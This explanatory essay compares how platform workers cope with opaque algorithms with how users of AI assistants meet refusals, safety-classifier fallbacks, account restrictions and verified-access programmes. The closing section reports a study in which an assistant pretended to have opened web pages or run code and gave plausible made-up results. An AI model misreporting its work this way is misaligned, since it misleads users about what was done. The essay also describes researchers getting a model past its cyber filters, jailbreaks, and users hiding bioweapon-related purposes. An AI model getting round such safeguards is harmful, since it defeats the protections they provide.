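# What platform workers' adaptation to opaque algorithms predicts about users of AI assistants

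## Working under rules one cannot see

Platform work is paid work that people find and do through an app or website, such as driving for Uber, letting a flat on Airbnb, taking design jobs on Upwork or publishing videos on YouTube. About 43 million people in the European Union work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). Platform companies use software for much of what a manager would otherwise do, including assigning jobs, setting pay, rating and ranking work, and disciplining workers, for example by closing their accounts. This is called algorithmic management. For example, an Uber driver's phone offers a trip at a set price, with no dispatcher or supervisor involved.

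Platform workers rarely know all the rules they work under. An opaque algorithm is an automated system whose rules are partly or wholly hidden from the people it affects. For about a decade, researchers have studied how platform workers cope with such systems. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude have been widely used for less time, but their users also face partly hidden rules. An assistant may refuse a request, or the company behind it may pass the request to a weaker model or count it against the user's account. Whether the platform research predicts how these users will behave depends on how similar the two situations are, and judging that requires some detail about what platform workers can and cannot see.

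### What the platforms show and what they hide

An Airbnb host depends on search rank, the position of a listing among the results a guest sees. Airbnb's *How search results work*, a help page for hosts, says that quality, popularity, price and location heavily influence rank, and that a host's cancellations, speed of reply and rejected booking requests also affect it. Airbnb gives no weights, so a host cannot work out whether a ten per cent discount would help a listing more than new photographs. The company also adjusts results to each guest's past behaviour, so a listing has no single rank for the host to look up.

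The software controls more of a ride-hail driver's work. It assigns trip requests (dispatch), sets the pay for each trip, and enforces the targets that can lead to deactivation, meaning suspension or permanent removal from the app. In a growing number of US cities, Uber now shows drivers the estimated fare and drop-off point before they accept a trip (*More transparency with Upfront Fares*, 2025). In the same notice, Uber says it will no longer post set rates for time and distance, and it lists some factors that affect a fare, including demand at the destination, without saying how they combine. When the news outlet The Markup (2022) asked how the algorithm calculates fares, Uber's representative did not answer the question. Drivers therefore know more about each offer than they used to, but less about how Uber calculates the fare. Human Rights Watch (2025) found that six of the seven large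 US platforms it examined use opaque rules to assign jobs and set pay.

Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, summarises each freelancer's record as a percentage called the Job Success Score, which affects where they appear in clients' searches. Upwork publishes an outline formula: successful contract outcomes minus negative ones, divided by all outcomes. If every contract counted equally, a freelancer with nine good contracts and one bad one would score (9 − 1) / 10, or 80 per cent. Upwork warns that freelancers who score below 79 per cent may find it difficult to win new projects. But Upwork gives more weight to better-paid jobs, and a long contract can count as up to eight jobs. Until recently, clients could also leave private feedback that affected the score. Upwork has stopped collecting it because, according to the company's *How to view and share your feedback from clients*, people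 found it "unclear and confusing", although the help page on score insights still mentions it.

YouTube creators need the platform to recommend their videos, let them earn advertising income, and leave their channels up. YouTube names three groups of signals behind its recommendations: whether people choose a video, whether they keep watching, and whether they enjoyed it. It advises creators to ask what their audience likes instead of what the algorithm likes. The rules on income and removal have been harder to follow in 2026. YouTube has terminated 16 channels in a campaign against low-quality AI-made videos, and in June *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (Constantin, 2026) reported complaints from human creators who never show their faces that the campaign penalised them too. In July, according to *YouTube Explains What Can Stop A Channel Getting Paid* (Southern,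 2026), the company spelled out three kinds of content that can stop a channel earning and said it was clarifying existing rules. By September, people who film the police were saying in *Why is YouTube demonetizing so many cop watchers?* (Graham and Janis, 2026) that their channels had suddenly lost advertising income, though their accounts do not establish why. *Your favorite YouTube channel could suddenly appear blank* (Oberoi, 2026) describes a softer procedure that YouTube has since begun testing for some channels facing termination over spam. The creator gets 30 days to fix or remove the offending videos, or can delete the whole library and keep the subscribers.

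These people all see outcomes and have to infer the causes. Wang (2026) points out in *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work* that an empty calendar may mean demand has fallen, clients want something else, a change to the worker's profile had an effect, or the platform intervened. Platforms have a reason to withhold some details, since people who know a ranking formula can exploit it. Wang notes that EU law requires platforms to disclose their main ranking parameters to business users but lets them withhold details that would make manipulation possible. A newer EU law, the Platform Work Directive, gives workers rights to information about automated systems and to human review of significant decisions. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law, and Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* that all but four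 missed the deadline.

### Guessing at the rules

A folk theory is a person's working explanation of how a system behaves, built from experience and hearsay. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) describes a UK workshop where an Uber driver gave an example. The driver said that when no trip requests arrive, it is natural to wonder "is it because I just rejected two just now?", but had no way to check.

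People then act on such theories. Anticipatory adaptation is changing one's behaviour to suit what one expects a system to reward or punish. For example, an Airbnb host might switch on instant booking in the hope of a better rank. This guess is reasonable, because Airbnb says that instantly bookable listings may rank higher. Sometimes people adapt by giving something up. A chilling effect occurs when people avoid permitted activity because they fear being penalised or watched. Drivers are formally free to decline a trip, but the driver at the workshop concluded, "I'd better accept whether it suits me or not".

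Gaming, by contrast, means changing what a system measures without changing what its designers want it to measure. Rosenblat and Stark (2016), in *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries*, heard from Uber drivers about passengers inside an area of raised fares who placed their pick-up pin just outside it and then phoned the driver to redirect the car. Other cases are harder to classify. Some drivers reported ending a trip early, which lowers the fare, in the hope of a better rating. A passenger who pays less may well be more satisfied, which is what the rating is meant to measure.

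### Withheld information as a means of control

The argument that unequal information is itself a means of control goes back to the same 2016 study. Alex Rosenblat, a researcher at the Data & Society institute, and Luke Stark of New York University followed drivers' online forums for nine months, from December 2014 to September 2015. They collected about 1,350 items from five forums and interviewed seven drivers. (They credit an earlier study, by Lee and colleagues in 2015, with coining the term algorithmic management.)

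Uber was then telling its US drivers that they were entrepreneurs who could work when and where they liked. Rosenblat and Stark asked how the company still got fairly uniform service from them, and attributed much of it to the information the app withheld. Drivers had about 15 seconds to accept a request and could see neither the destination nor the fare. Some trips were hardly worth making. In Savannah, Georgia, the minimum fare was $5, from which Uber took a $1 fee and at least 20 per cent of the remainder, leaving the driver at most $3.20 before fuel. Drivers might have declined such trips if they had known the fare in advance, but they had to accept requests without knowing it, and they risked deactivation if they declined or cancelled too often.

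Surge pricing, which raises fares at busy times, influenced drivers in a similar way. The app showed a map of areas where fares had gone up, but the price depended on the passenger's location, so a driver who travelled to an area at 3.5 times the usual fare might receive a request from a neighbouring area at 1.5 times. Uber also sent messages forecasting high demand in much the same words it used for measured demand. Drivers who tried to log off could receive a message urging them to stay. Drivers also needed an average rating of around 4.6 out of 5 to remain active. They could not see exactly how Uber calculated it, so they offered passengers bottled water and phone chargers to be safe.

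In each case the company withholds a fact that drivers would have used to choose in their own interest. This affects drivers much as an instruction would, but the company can maintain that it gave none. That mattered legally because drivers were suing to be recognised as employees, and Uber told the court that its advice on ratings consisted of suggestions drivers could follow or ignore.

Part of this has an innocent explanation, since hiding the destination can stop drivers from refusing to serve certain neighbourhoods, as Rosenblat and Stark acknowledge. They also concede that people who post on forums may be more opinionated or aggrieved than other drivers. Their evidence shows how the app's design could steer anyone who used it, but does not measure how much drivers' behaviour shifted. The blind acceptance they documented has also given way to upfront fares in many places. However, an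 undated notice from Uber to its drivers suggests that the company still withholds information to influence them. Drivers who decline too many requests can no longer see trip details until they have accepted five of their last ten. Here Uber openly uses information as a reward for compliance, which supports the 2016 argument more strongly than some of the original material does. *The Taking Economy*, by Calo and Rosenblat, later extended the critique to the sharing economy generally, including Airbnb.

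### What Uber's pay records show

Drivers in 2015 at least knew their rates. In the UK, too, Uber originally charged by time and distance and kept a fixed share of the fare, first 20 and then 25 per cent, so drivers could check their pay. In February 2023 Uber introduced dynamic pricing in London, and by that summer had extended it to the rest of the country. The passenger's fare and the driver's pay now vary separately from trip to trip, depending partly on factors that Uber does not disclose. Uber also removed the passenger's fare from drivers' weekly statements and barred drivers from asking passengers what they had paid.

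Binns and colleagues, most of them computer scientists at Oxford, got around this by using UK data protection law, which entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds on them. Working with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that files such requests for gig workers, they gathered the records of 258 drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. The files did not link payments to trips, so the researchers matched them by timestamp.

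| Measure | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour, counting time spent waiting for requests (inflation-adjusted, one year each side) | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Pay per hour, counting only time driving to or carrying a passenger (same basis) | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's share of the fare | 25% (fixed) | 29% (median) |
| Fare revenue left to Uber per driver hour on a trip, after the driver's pay (2020 to early 2022; March 2023 to October 2024) | £8.47 | £11.70 |

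All the pay figures are before fuel, insurance and other costs. The last row shows a rise of 38 per cent, but Binns and colleagues do not say they adjusted it for inflation. Prices in Britain rose steeply over the period, so some of the increase probably reflects inflation.

Uber's average share of the fare has stayed at 25 per cent, as the company has said in public, but the share varies widely between trips. Uber keeps more than half of the fare on some trips and makes a loss on others. Its share tends to be largest on the most expensive rides, where drivers earn less per minute than on cheaper ones. Uber's *How can pricing serve riders and drivers?* justifies the variation by saying that the company commits to a price before the trip, based on an estimate, and uses trips with high fees to hold down prices elsewhere. This may be true, but drivers still cannot tell what Uber took from any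 given trip, even with the weekly average it began disclosing to them at the end of 2024.

Among 114 drivers with records for the full year before and after the change, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more, although the two groups had been on similar pay before. Hours worked and years of experience did not explain the difference. The drivers whose pay rose did accept a somewhat higher proportion of requests. This could be because Uber punishes refusals, but drivers who accept more trips also spend less time waiting, and that alone could raise hourly pay. Even with the company's own records, the researchers could not answer the question that the driver at the workshop was asking.

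Binns and colleagues also tested how well past experience predicts pay by training a statistical model on one year's trips, using more than 60 variables such as distance, duration and time of day, and having it predict pay in a later year. On their scale, 1 is perfect prediction, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a negative score is worse than that. A model trained on 2021 scored 0.84 on trips from 2022, but one trained on 2022 scored −54 on trips from 2023. They conclude that what drivers had learned about which trips pay well may no longer help them. Such an extreme score calls for some caution, because a model trained on 2017 scored 0.79 on 2023, which is hard to explain if pricing had changed completely. Uber also changed how it recorded some payments in 2022, so changes in the data could explain part of the drop. A model trained on 2023 scored 0.89 on 2024, so the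 new pricing apparently follows regular patterns. Someone with the pooled records of many drivers could relearn those patterns, but a single driver has only their own trips to learn from.

The sample is small compared with the roughly 100,000 Uber drivers in the UK, and its members volunteered, some perhaps because they already had a grievance. The researchers do not claim that dynamic pricing caused the fall in pay, since passenger demand and the number of drivers were changing at the same time. That uncertainty matters less for understanding opacity, because the variable cut and the missing fare are features of the system whatever their effect on earnings.

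### When a finding carries over

People who use AI assistants may not react to hidden rules as these drivers did, because their conditions can differ. When a driver accepts an unwanted trip, Uber is keeping a record of refusals, the driver's income depends on the next request, and the driver has no easy way to test whether the theory is true. Someone whose assistant refuses a question may be able to reword it at once and lose only a minute, and so has little reason to behave like an Uber driver. If rewording the question could put at risk an account that their job depends on, they have much more reason to.

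A finding about platform workers, whether from interviews with Airbnb hosts or research on freelancers scored by ratings, therefore applies to users of AI assistants only if the conditions that produced it are present for them too. That depends on what the user stands to lose, whether past requests count against later ones, and how much the user can see when a rule takes effect.

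## How an AI assistant refuses, reroutes or restricts a request

An AI company uses written rules, training and automatic filters to control what its assistant will do for a user. Together these make up the company's refusal policy. Different parts of the policy can stop the same request, and what the user sees depends on which part stopped it.

A nurse whose patient may have swallowed a plant toxin might ask an assistant how the toxin acts and what dose is dangerous. A software developer might ask it to check some code for security flaws, then to show how an attacker could use one of them. Both requests are dual-use, meaning that the same answer could also help someone do harm. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, points out in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from someone repairing software or from someone planning to break into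 it. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, has the same difficulty with biology. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

### Refusals and partial answers

Sometimes the model itself declines a request. Companies train their models to refuse clearly harmful requests, such as those for help stealing passwords, and the user gets an ordinary reply saying the assistant cannot help. The model would probably not refuse the nurse or the developer. Anthropic says in its safety report on Claude Opus 5, one of its 2026 models, that the model refused benign requests at one of the lowest rates of any recent model.

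A model may also answer only part of a question. The nurse might get a list of symptoms and advice to call a poison centre, but no dose. This is harder to recognise than a refusal because someone who does not know the subject cannot tell that anything is missing. There is little evidence on how often it happens. Anthropic noticed the opposite problem in Opus 5, which gave longer and more detailed answers than the company wanted in some conversations about reducing the harm from risky behaviour.

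A company can also impose a silent limit, meaning it deliberately weakens answers without telling the user. Claude Fable 5 launched with a silent limit on requests about AI development, but Anthropic soon replaced it with a visible switch to another model.

### The safety classifier

Anthropic and OpenAI also use safety classifiers, which are separate, smaller AI systems that flag risky requests or answers. To build one, Anthropic writes a set of rules, which it calls a constitution, for telling allowed content from restricted content. It then trains the classifier on examples it prepares from those rules. The classifier runs during the conversation and can stop the model from responding.

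A classifier can miss a harmful request or flag a harmless one, and Anthropic would rather flag too much. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it deliberately sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests it knows are probably benign, which it calls the safety margin. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model or its filters into allowing something forbidden. A jailbreak that gets only slightly past the boundary reaches material that is probably harmless.

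A mistaken refusal occurs when a filter stops a request that the policy was meant to allow. The term is less clear-cut for blocks inside the safety margin, because Anthropic calls them false positives although it chose to have them. The user cannot tell such a block from a plain error.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a much larger safety margin than any of its earlier models, and the model blocked almost every biology query. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* used the question "What is protein?" to illustrate how strict the filters were. The over-blocking became a running joke, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), and some users reported that their sessions stopped mid-task. The nurse's question would almost certainly have triggered the classifier in June, whatever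 its wording.

Anthropic added the filter because its tests indicated that Fable 5 could provide capabilities unavailable elsewhere to someone developing a biological weapon. The company argues that a better filter would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months, whereas a crude one let people in other fields start using the model at once. The argument is reasonable, but people who work with biology bore most of the burden.

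### Falling back to a weaker model

A company can respond to a flagged request with a fallback, passing it to a less capable model instead of refusing it. When Fable's classifiers flag a request, it usually goes to a model from Opus, a less capable line of Claude models. The nurse would see a notice that the model had switched, then an answer labeled with the name of the model that wrote it.

The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. Anthropic warns on its help page that Fable may fall back again if the original request is still in the conversation, and says that editing the previous message before retrying often helps. Opus has its own filters and may block the request too. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the two latest versions of Opus can also fall back to a weaker model, with the same kind of notice. Users who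 think a block was a mistake can report it through a feedback button, and Anthropic says these reports help it narrow the safeguards.

The notice shows that a rule has taken effect but may not show which one. OffSeq's *Fable 5 is unusable at this point* reproduces a notice that a user doing security research received in June. It said that the model's safeguards had "flagged something in this session" and that this sometimes happens with safe conversations. The user could not tell which message or words had caused the switch. Developers who connect their own software to Claude through its API (application programming interface) get a little more information, because the API labels a refusal with a category such as "cyber", according to Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*. But developers have to set up fallbacks themselves, and without one they get only the refusal.

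How much a user loses from a fallback depends on the task. *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's September announcement of an updated model, includes scores for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions, Fable 5.1 scored 60.9 per cent without tools and Opus 5 scored 56.6. The gap was much wider on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, where Fable 5.1 scored 52.6 per cent and Opus 5 scored 29.0. Anthropic tested Fable with its safeguards on, so Opus models did some of the work credited to Fable, and the true gaps may be larger. A nurse with a factual question would probably lose little from a fallback, but a scientist in the middle of a long computational project could lose a lot.

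### How Fable's rules changed

In August Anthropic narrowed the biology filter. It rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In the company's tests, the change cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85 per cent.

That figure is for Anthropic's products combined, so the reduction in any one of them, such as the chat app or the coding tool Claude Code, could be larger or smaller. It also does not measure what share of the remaining fallbacks are mistakes. In September the company described the same 85 per cent as a fall in flags on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine, which is narrower than a fall in all biology fallbacks.

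Anthropic says that people asking about symptoms or lab results should now see far fewer fallbacks, and that healthcare professionals can get more help with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back. The nurse's question is both clinical and toxicological, so the nurse cannot tell from the announcement whether Fable will answer it, and can find out most easily by asking.

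In cybersecurity, the rules first became stricter and then looser. Some developers had met unexpected blocks before Fable existed. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) describes one from April, when Claude Code stopped a request for help with new configuration options for git hooks (scripts that run automatically when programmers save or share code). Fable 5 then launched with filters that blocked searches for vulnerabilities (security flaws) and requests for exploits (code that takes advantage of those flaws).

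Researchers at Amazon soon got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities anyway. The US government learned of their report and imposed export controls on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

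Fable 5.1 reversed part of this in September by allowing users to search for vulnerabilities. Requests for exploits and penetration testing (attacking a system with permission, to find its weaknesses) still went to Opus. Anthropic told Claude Code users to expect around 60 per cent fewer interruptions per session from the cyber filters. Part of that reduction comes from allowing work the company used to restrict, so the classifier did not necessarily become 60 per cent more accurate.

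The developer's request to check code for flaws had therefore gone from restricted to allowed in less than three months. A user who learned in July to avoid the subject would have been following an outdated rule by September. The rules for biological research changed less. Fable 5.1 continued to send requests about life sciences research and development to Opus, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the November version has strong safeguards in both biology and cybersecurity.

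### Restrictions on the account

Companies also look for patterns across many requests, which is particularly useful in biology, where each request may look legitimate by itself. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that the company cut off researchers who had tried to hide the purpose of their work. One had also reached Claude from an unsupported region through computers in the United States. TIME's earlier *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reports that the company removes users who consistently try to jailbreak the model.

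One question from a nurse is very different from either case, and neither article suggests that anyone has lost an account over ordinary rewording. Still, Anthropic advises people to edit a blocked message and try again, while also watching for people who repeatedly try to get around its filters. Users cannot see how the company distinguishes the two.

OpenAI publishes more about how it restricts accounts over cybersecurity. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for Codex, its coding agent, which can write and run code for hours with little supervision. OpenAI used classifiers to look for suspicious activity and rerouted high-risk traffic to an older model, GPT-5.2. The rerouting could apply to an account as well as a single request. *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI's guide for Codex users, said people with affected accounts could regain the newer model by joining a verified access programme.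 OpenAI said it planned to move to checking individual requests in most cases.

OpenAI began rerouting requests slightly before it added notices. At first, only a test version of Codex's command-line tool showed users a notice when the model had changed, and OpenAI promised the same for other versions within days. Until then, a developer using another version could receive the weaker model's work without being notified on screen. In August, OpenAI's help page for approved cybersecurity users still listed temporary access limits and rerouting to a fallback model among the things they might encounter.

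Different rules apply to developers who use OpenAI's models through its API. According to the late November version of OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* guide, these rules cover models that the company considers especially capable in cybersecurity, including GPT-6 Cyber. If suspicious activity passes thresholds that the guide does not specify, OpenAI can temporarily revoke access to the model, and further requests return an error. The guide mentions a seven-day restriction, and customers who want access back sooner can contact support.

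Such a restriction can affect people who did nothing to cause it. OpenAI may cut off a whole organisation if the business does not give it a separate identifier for each user. If the business does, OpenAI may restrict only the user concerned, after a human review and warnings. OpenAI also blocks individual requests from organisations that have arranged for it not to retain their data, and the error can appear when part of the answer is already on the screen. The developer who asks Claude for a demonstration exploit may lose a minute, but the same request through OpenAI's API could contribute to a whole team losing the model for a week if it helped push activity over the threshold.

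### Verified access

Both companies run verified access programmes, which relax restrictions for people whose identity or profession they have checked. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three levels since October:

- Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and confirming that a vulnerability is real. Individuals on paid plans can apply with government-issued identification and sometimes a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
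- Red Team Access covers penetration testing and writing exploits. Only organisations can apply, and they need evidence such as professional certifications or past test reports. The target is two weeks, but reviews are taking longer because of high demand.
- Specialized Access is for authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids. Anthropic reviews these applications together with the US government.

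The developer can ask a generally available Claude model to review code without joining the program. Defense Access should be enough to confirm that a flaw is real. Developing exploits falls under Red Team Access, which is closed to a developer working alone.

Anthropic warns approved users that its models and classifiers may still block permitted work. Fintable (2026) published an email in which the company invites an approved organisation to report such blocks through a form. Approved users must normally let Anthropic retain their data so that it can watch for misuse, and the company can narrow or withdraw their access if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

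OpenAI's cyber programme, now called Daybreak, has a level called Blue and a more restricted one called Red, which needs separate approval and gives access to specialist models. Each approval applies only to a particular person or project, model and product. In August OpenAI said on its help page that people who failed verification could not retry or appeal, and that support staff could not explain the result. It also apologised there to some individual members who had lost Blue access after it corrected a fault in its verification process. They had to reapply, with no guarantee of regaining access. For a security researcher who relies on the programme, losing access this way is closer to the deactivation that Uber drivers fear than anything the nurse is likely to experience.

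The cyber programmes would not help the nurse anyway, because Anthropic's leaves its biology safeguards in place. Anthropic has a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, for professional research and development. According to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, the company was enrolling the first participants in August, while other researchers in biology and chemistry remained limited to Opus models. Anthropic has since expanded the programme, but it is not intended for a nurse with an occasional question about poisoning.

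### What users can find out

In a 2025 USENIX Security paper, Lan Gao and colleagues at the University of Chicago studied how companies explain their restrictions and how users experience them. They first read the public policies of 14 generative AI tools. Most companies said what they prohibited, but often scattered the guidance across terms of service, FAQs and support pages. Few explained clearly how to report a problem or appeal a decision.

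The researchers then analysed more than a thousand Reddit posts about moderation in these tools. Users generally thought the tools blocked obviously malicious content well. The complaints came from people with innocent purposes, such as novelists whose historical or fantasy stories contained violence and artists who had used an ambiguous word. Explanations were often generic, and appeals could be very slow. One user described being "afraid of triggering arbitrary warnings, and then just not using it".

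People are more likely to post about a filter when it annoys them, so the study cannot show how common these problems were. It also predates the labelled fallbacks of 2026, which make at least some decisions easier to see. Users reported that identical requests could get different results, apparently depending on luck or on the account. If so, a user trying to learn the rules cannot be sure that a reworded question succeeded because of the new wording.

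Gao and colleagues recommend clearer policies, more useful feedback, and warnings in place of some blocks. They also want companies to disclose their lists of banned terms. Publishing the lists would help the novelist, but it would also help someone disguise a dangerous request, which Anthropic says sophisticated attackers already know how to do. Platforms withhold details of their ranking formulas for the same reason.

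### Platforms and assistants compared

How far the platform findings apply to users of AI assistants depends on six conditions: the size of the penalty, the visibility of the decision, the speed of feedback, the difficulty of trying again, the user's dependence on the system, and competition between users. Most of these conditions differ considerably between a single blocked request and a restricted account, so the table lists the two separately.

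How much users depend on a particular AI model varies with their work. When Anthropic investigated the Amazon report, it found that many less capable models, including some from other companies, could identify the same vulnerabilities, so a developer whom Fable refused could have used another model for that task. A biologist who needs the strongest model for a long project has fewer options.

The two settings differ most in how much people compete. Airbnb hosts compete for search rank, so when one listing moves up, others move down, and a trick loses its value once every host uses it. But if the nurse rewords a refused request and gets an answer, nobody else's answer gets worse. Verified access may introduce some competition between businesses, since a security firm with Red Team Access can do work with Claude that an unapproved rival cannot.

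| Condition | Platform worker | Assistant user after one refusal or fallback | Assistant user facing an account restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the penalty | Lost bookings, trips or advertising income; at worst, removal from the platform | Usually a minute's delay or a weaker answer; more for specialised work | Days without a model, sometimes for a whole organisation; at worst, loss of the account |
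| Visibility of the decision | Workers see the result but often not the cause | Refusals and labelled fallbacks are visible, though the exact trigger often is not; partial answers may go unnoticed | The loss of access is visible; the threshold is not |
| Speed of feedback | Often slow, and mixed up with changes in demand | Usually seconds | Possibly none until a warning or the restriction itself |
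| Cost of another try | Often high, because declined trips and poor reviews stay on record | Usually low, though results may vary by chance | Possibly high, because further flags may count against the account |
| Dependence and alternatives | High for workers who earn most of their income on one platform | Low for everyday questions; higher for work that needs the strongest models | High for professionals who rely on one company's models or verified access |
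| Competition between users | Strong for search rank and jobs | None: one user's answer does not displace another's | Little, except between businesses with and without verified access |

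## How people form theories about hidden rules

A folk theory usually starts with an unexpected outcome. The person guesses at a cause, changes what they do and watches what happens next. If the result seems to fit the guess, they come to believe the theory. If it does not, they may revise the theory or decide that something else went wrong this time. Scientists work in a similar way, but they can repeat an experiment while keeping other conditions steady. An Airbnb host has one calendar, and demand for it changes from week to week, so the host cannot easily tell whether a change in bookings came from something they did.

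*Algorithmic management* (Cheng and Foley, 2019) analysed 545 posts about the algorithm from Airbnb's online forum for hosts. One host wrote that their bookings had fallen after they used Airbnb's dispute resolution system, and suspected that the algorithm had lowered their listing in the search results because of this. The host said that bookings were only just returning to their old level and that they would hesitate to use the system again.

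The host may have been right, but the end of a busy season could also explain the fall, and Cheng and Foley could not tell whether the penalty was real. The theory is also hard to correct, because a host who avoids the dispute system gets no more evidence about whether using it does any harm. If bookings stay healthy, the host may take that as proof that avoiding it was wise. A theory that tells people to avoid something can therefore last a long time, whether or not it is true.

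Another host had turned down some guests the previous summer and thought the algorithm might have pushed the listing to the end of the results. When the host searched to check, the listing did not appear at all, but once the host logged in, it "mysteriously" came up first. Since Airbnb adjusts results to the person searching, neither search showed the host what a typical guest would see.

### Airbnb hosts and the double negotiation

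In 2018 Shagun Jhaver, Yoni Karpfen and Judd Antin published a study of how hosts cope with this uncertainty, based on interviews with 15 of them. Karpfen was a research manager at Airbnb, and Antin was its director of research. According to the summary in Airbnb's *Understanding Double Negotiations in Algorithmic Evaluations*, hosts carry on a "double negotiation" in which they have to attract guests and also satisfy an algorithm whose workings they can only partly see.

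A host's efforts to please guests and to rank well in search often overlap, since a lower price may help with both. But guests can explain what they disliked. If a guest complains in a review that the flat was cold, the host can buy a heater. A fall in search rank comes with no explanation, and may have happened only because a neighbour's listing improved.

Some hosts therefore did things that were of no use to guests. The marketing website Marketoonist (2022) describes hosts acting on two of the theories Jhaver came across. Some logged on to Airbnb repeatedly throughout the day to improve their rank, and others marked their listings as "child safe" when they were not.

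A host could easily come to believe that logging on often improves rank. Hosts who check the site often probably also answer messages quickly, and Airbnb says that speed of reply affects rank, so they may do better even if Airbnb ignores the visits themselves. The habit takes little beyond time and worry, so a host has no strong reason to stop and find out whether it works. The false safety label is more serious because a family might rely on it.

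Jhaver and colleagues found that uncertainty about the algorithm and a feeling of having no control over it made some hosts anxious, a response the researchers called algorithmic anxiety. They also described hosts' coping strategies and suggested designs that might give hosts more confidence. Cheng and Foley later saw a similar pattern on the forum, where hosts felt more in control when a change appeared to work and more anxious when it failed.

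Fifteen interviews can show that such theories and feelings exist, but not how common they are. Airbnb's own researchers took part in the study, which if anything makes the anxiety more believable, since the company had little reason to exaggerate how much its algorithm worried people.

### Social feeds and ride-hail apps

People have to notice a hidden rule before they can form a theory about it. Facebook's News Feed selects and orders the posts each user sees, but in 2012 only 38 per cent of people knew this, according to Joho the Blog's *Karrie Karahalios* (2017), rough notes on a talk by a researcher in the field. Someone who did not know might have concluded that a friend had stopped posting.

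Eslami, Karahalios and colleagues (2016), in *First I "like" it, then I hide it*, interviewed 40 Facebook users before, during and after showing them alternative versions of what the feed algorithm produced. They identified ten folk theories, including the personal engagement theory, which holds that Facebook favours the people whose posts a user likes and clicks on. Some participants used an interface with "seams", or visible hints about what the algorithm had done. They quickly developed theories, though not necessarily correct ones.

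*Facebook's news feed algorithm is so mysterious*, a Quartz article about the study, points out that folk theories are often wrong. It mentions earlier research on how people think their heating works. Some people correctly treat a thermostat as a switch that turns the heating on and off to hold a set temperature. Others treat it as a valve and expect a higher setting to heat the house faster. On a cold evening, the second group turns the dial far too high, and the house gets warm. They don't compare this with the normal setting, which would have warmed the house just as fast. Similarly, the host who logs on ten times a day and then gets a booking doesn't see whether it would have come anyway.

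People use their theories of social feeds to decide what to post and to predict who will see it. A mistaken theory can be dangerous for someone who could face harassment if the wrong people saw a post. Results are also erratic. Register, Qin and Baughan compare users' experience of Instagram to having a parent who rewards them inconsistently. Drawing on attachment theory, which studies how people relate to those they depend on, they suggest that some users respond to the algorithm anxiously while others avoid it.

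Drivers try to reduce the uncertainty by comparing notes. In their 2015 study of ride-hail work, Lee and colleagues called this "fragmented social sensemaking". Many people contribute, but nobody has the authority to combine their ideas into one coherent account. Cheng and Foley thought the description also fitted Airbnb's forum.

Pooling experience can help people work out hidden rules, as it did when Binns and colleagues combined Uber drivers' pay records, but a forum collects stories rather than complete records. A driver who waits half an hour after declining two trips may well post about it, while one who gets another request at once has nothing to report. Readers would then see many posts suggesting that declining trips brings a penalty, even if the declines and the waits were unrelated. Rumour and paid advice can add to the problem by supplying ready-made theories.

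### Theories about chatbots

People also form folk theories about AI assistants. In *Into the black box*, Li, Kim and Lou (2026) used focus groups to study how non-specialists explain chatbots such as ChatGPT. The theories mainly concerned how a chatbot works and where its knowledge comes from, what it is like, and what users can expect from it. Participants built them by interpreting terms such as "machine learning", drawing conclusions from their own conversations with chatbots, and comparing chatbots to familiar objects.

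Any of these methods could mislead someone about refusals. A user might take "machine learning" to mean that a chatbot learns from each conversation, and so expect it to remember an explanation given last week. A user who thinks of a chatbot as a search engine with a list of banned words will look for a synonym, while someone who thinks of it as a cautious clerk will offer a justification. Li and colleagues found that people's theories shape how they deal with chatbots, and the same is true on platforms. But refusal rules were not one of the three main areas, so the focus groups provide little evidence about which theories of refusal are common.

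A study of programming questions shows more clearly how a false theory can survive. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, screened 11,429 conversations about Python programming from 2023 and 2024, held on a free chat service that ran OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The service could only read and write text, but in 450 of the conversations, about 4 per cent, users wrote as if the assistant could do something else, such as open a web page, run code or remember an earlier session.

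The assistant plainly refused in only a minority of those conversations. In others it gave a qualified answer or pretended to have done what the user asked. Among the most common misconceptions, refusals were rarest where pretending was easiest. Someone who tested the assistant by pasting in a link might get a plausible summary of a page it had never opened, which would seem to confirm the false theory that it could open links.

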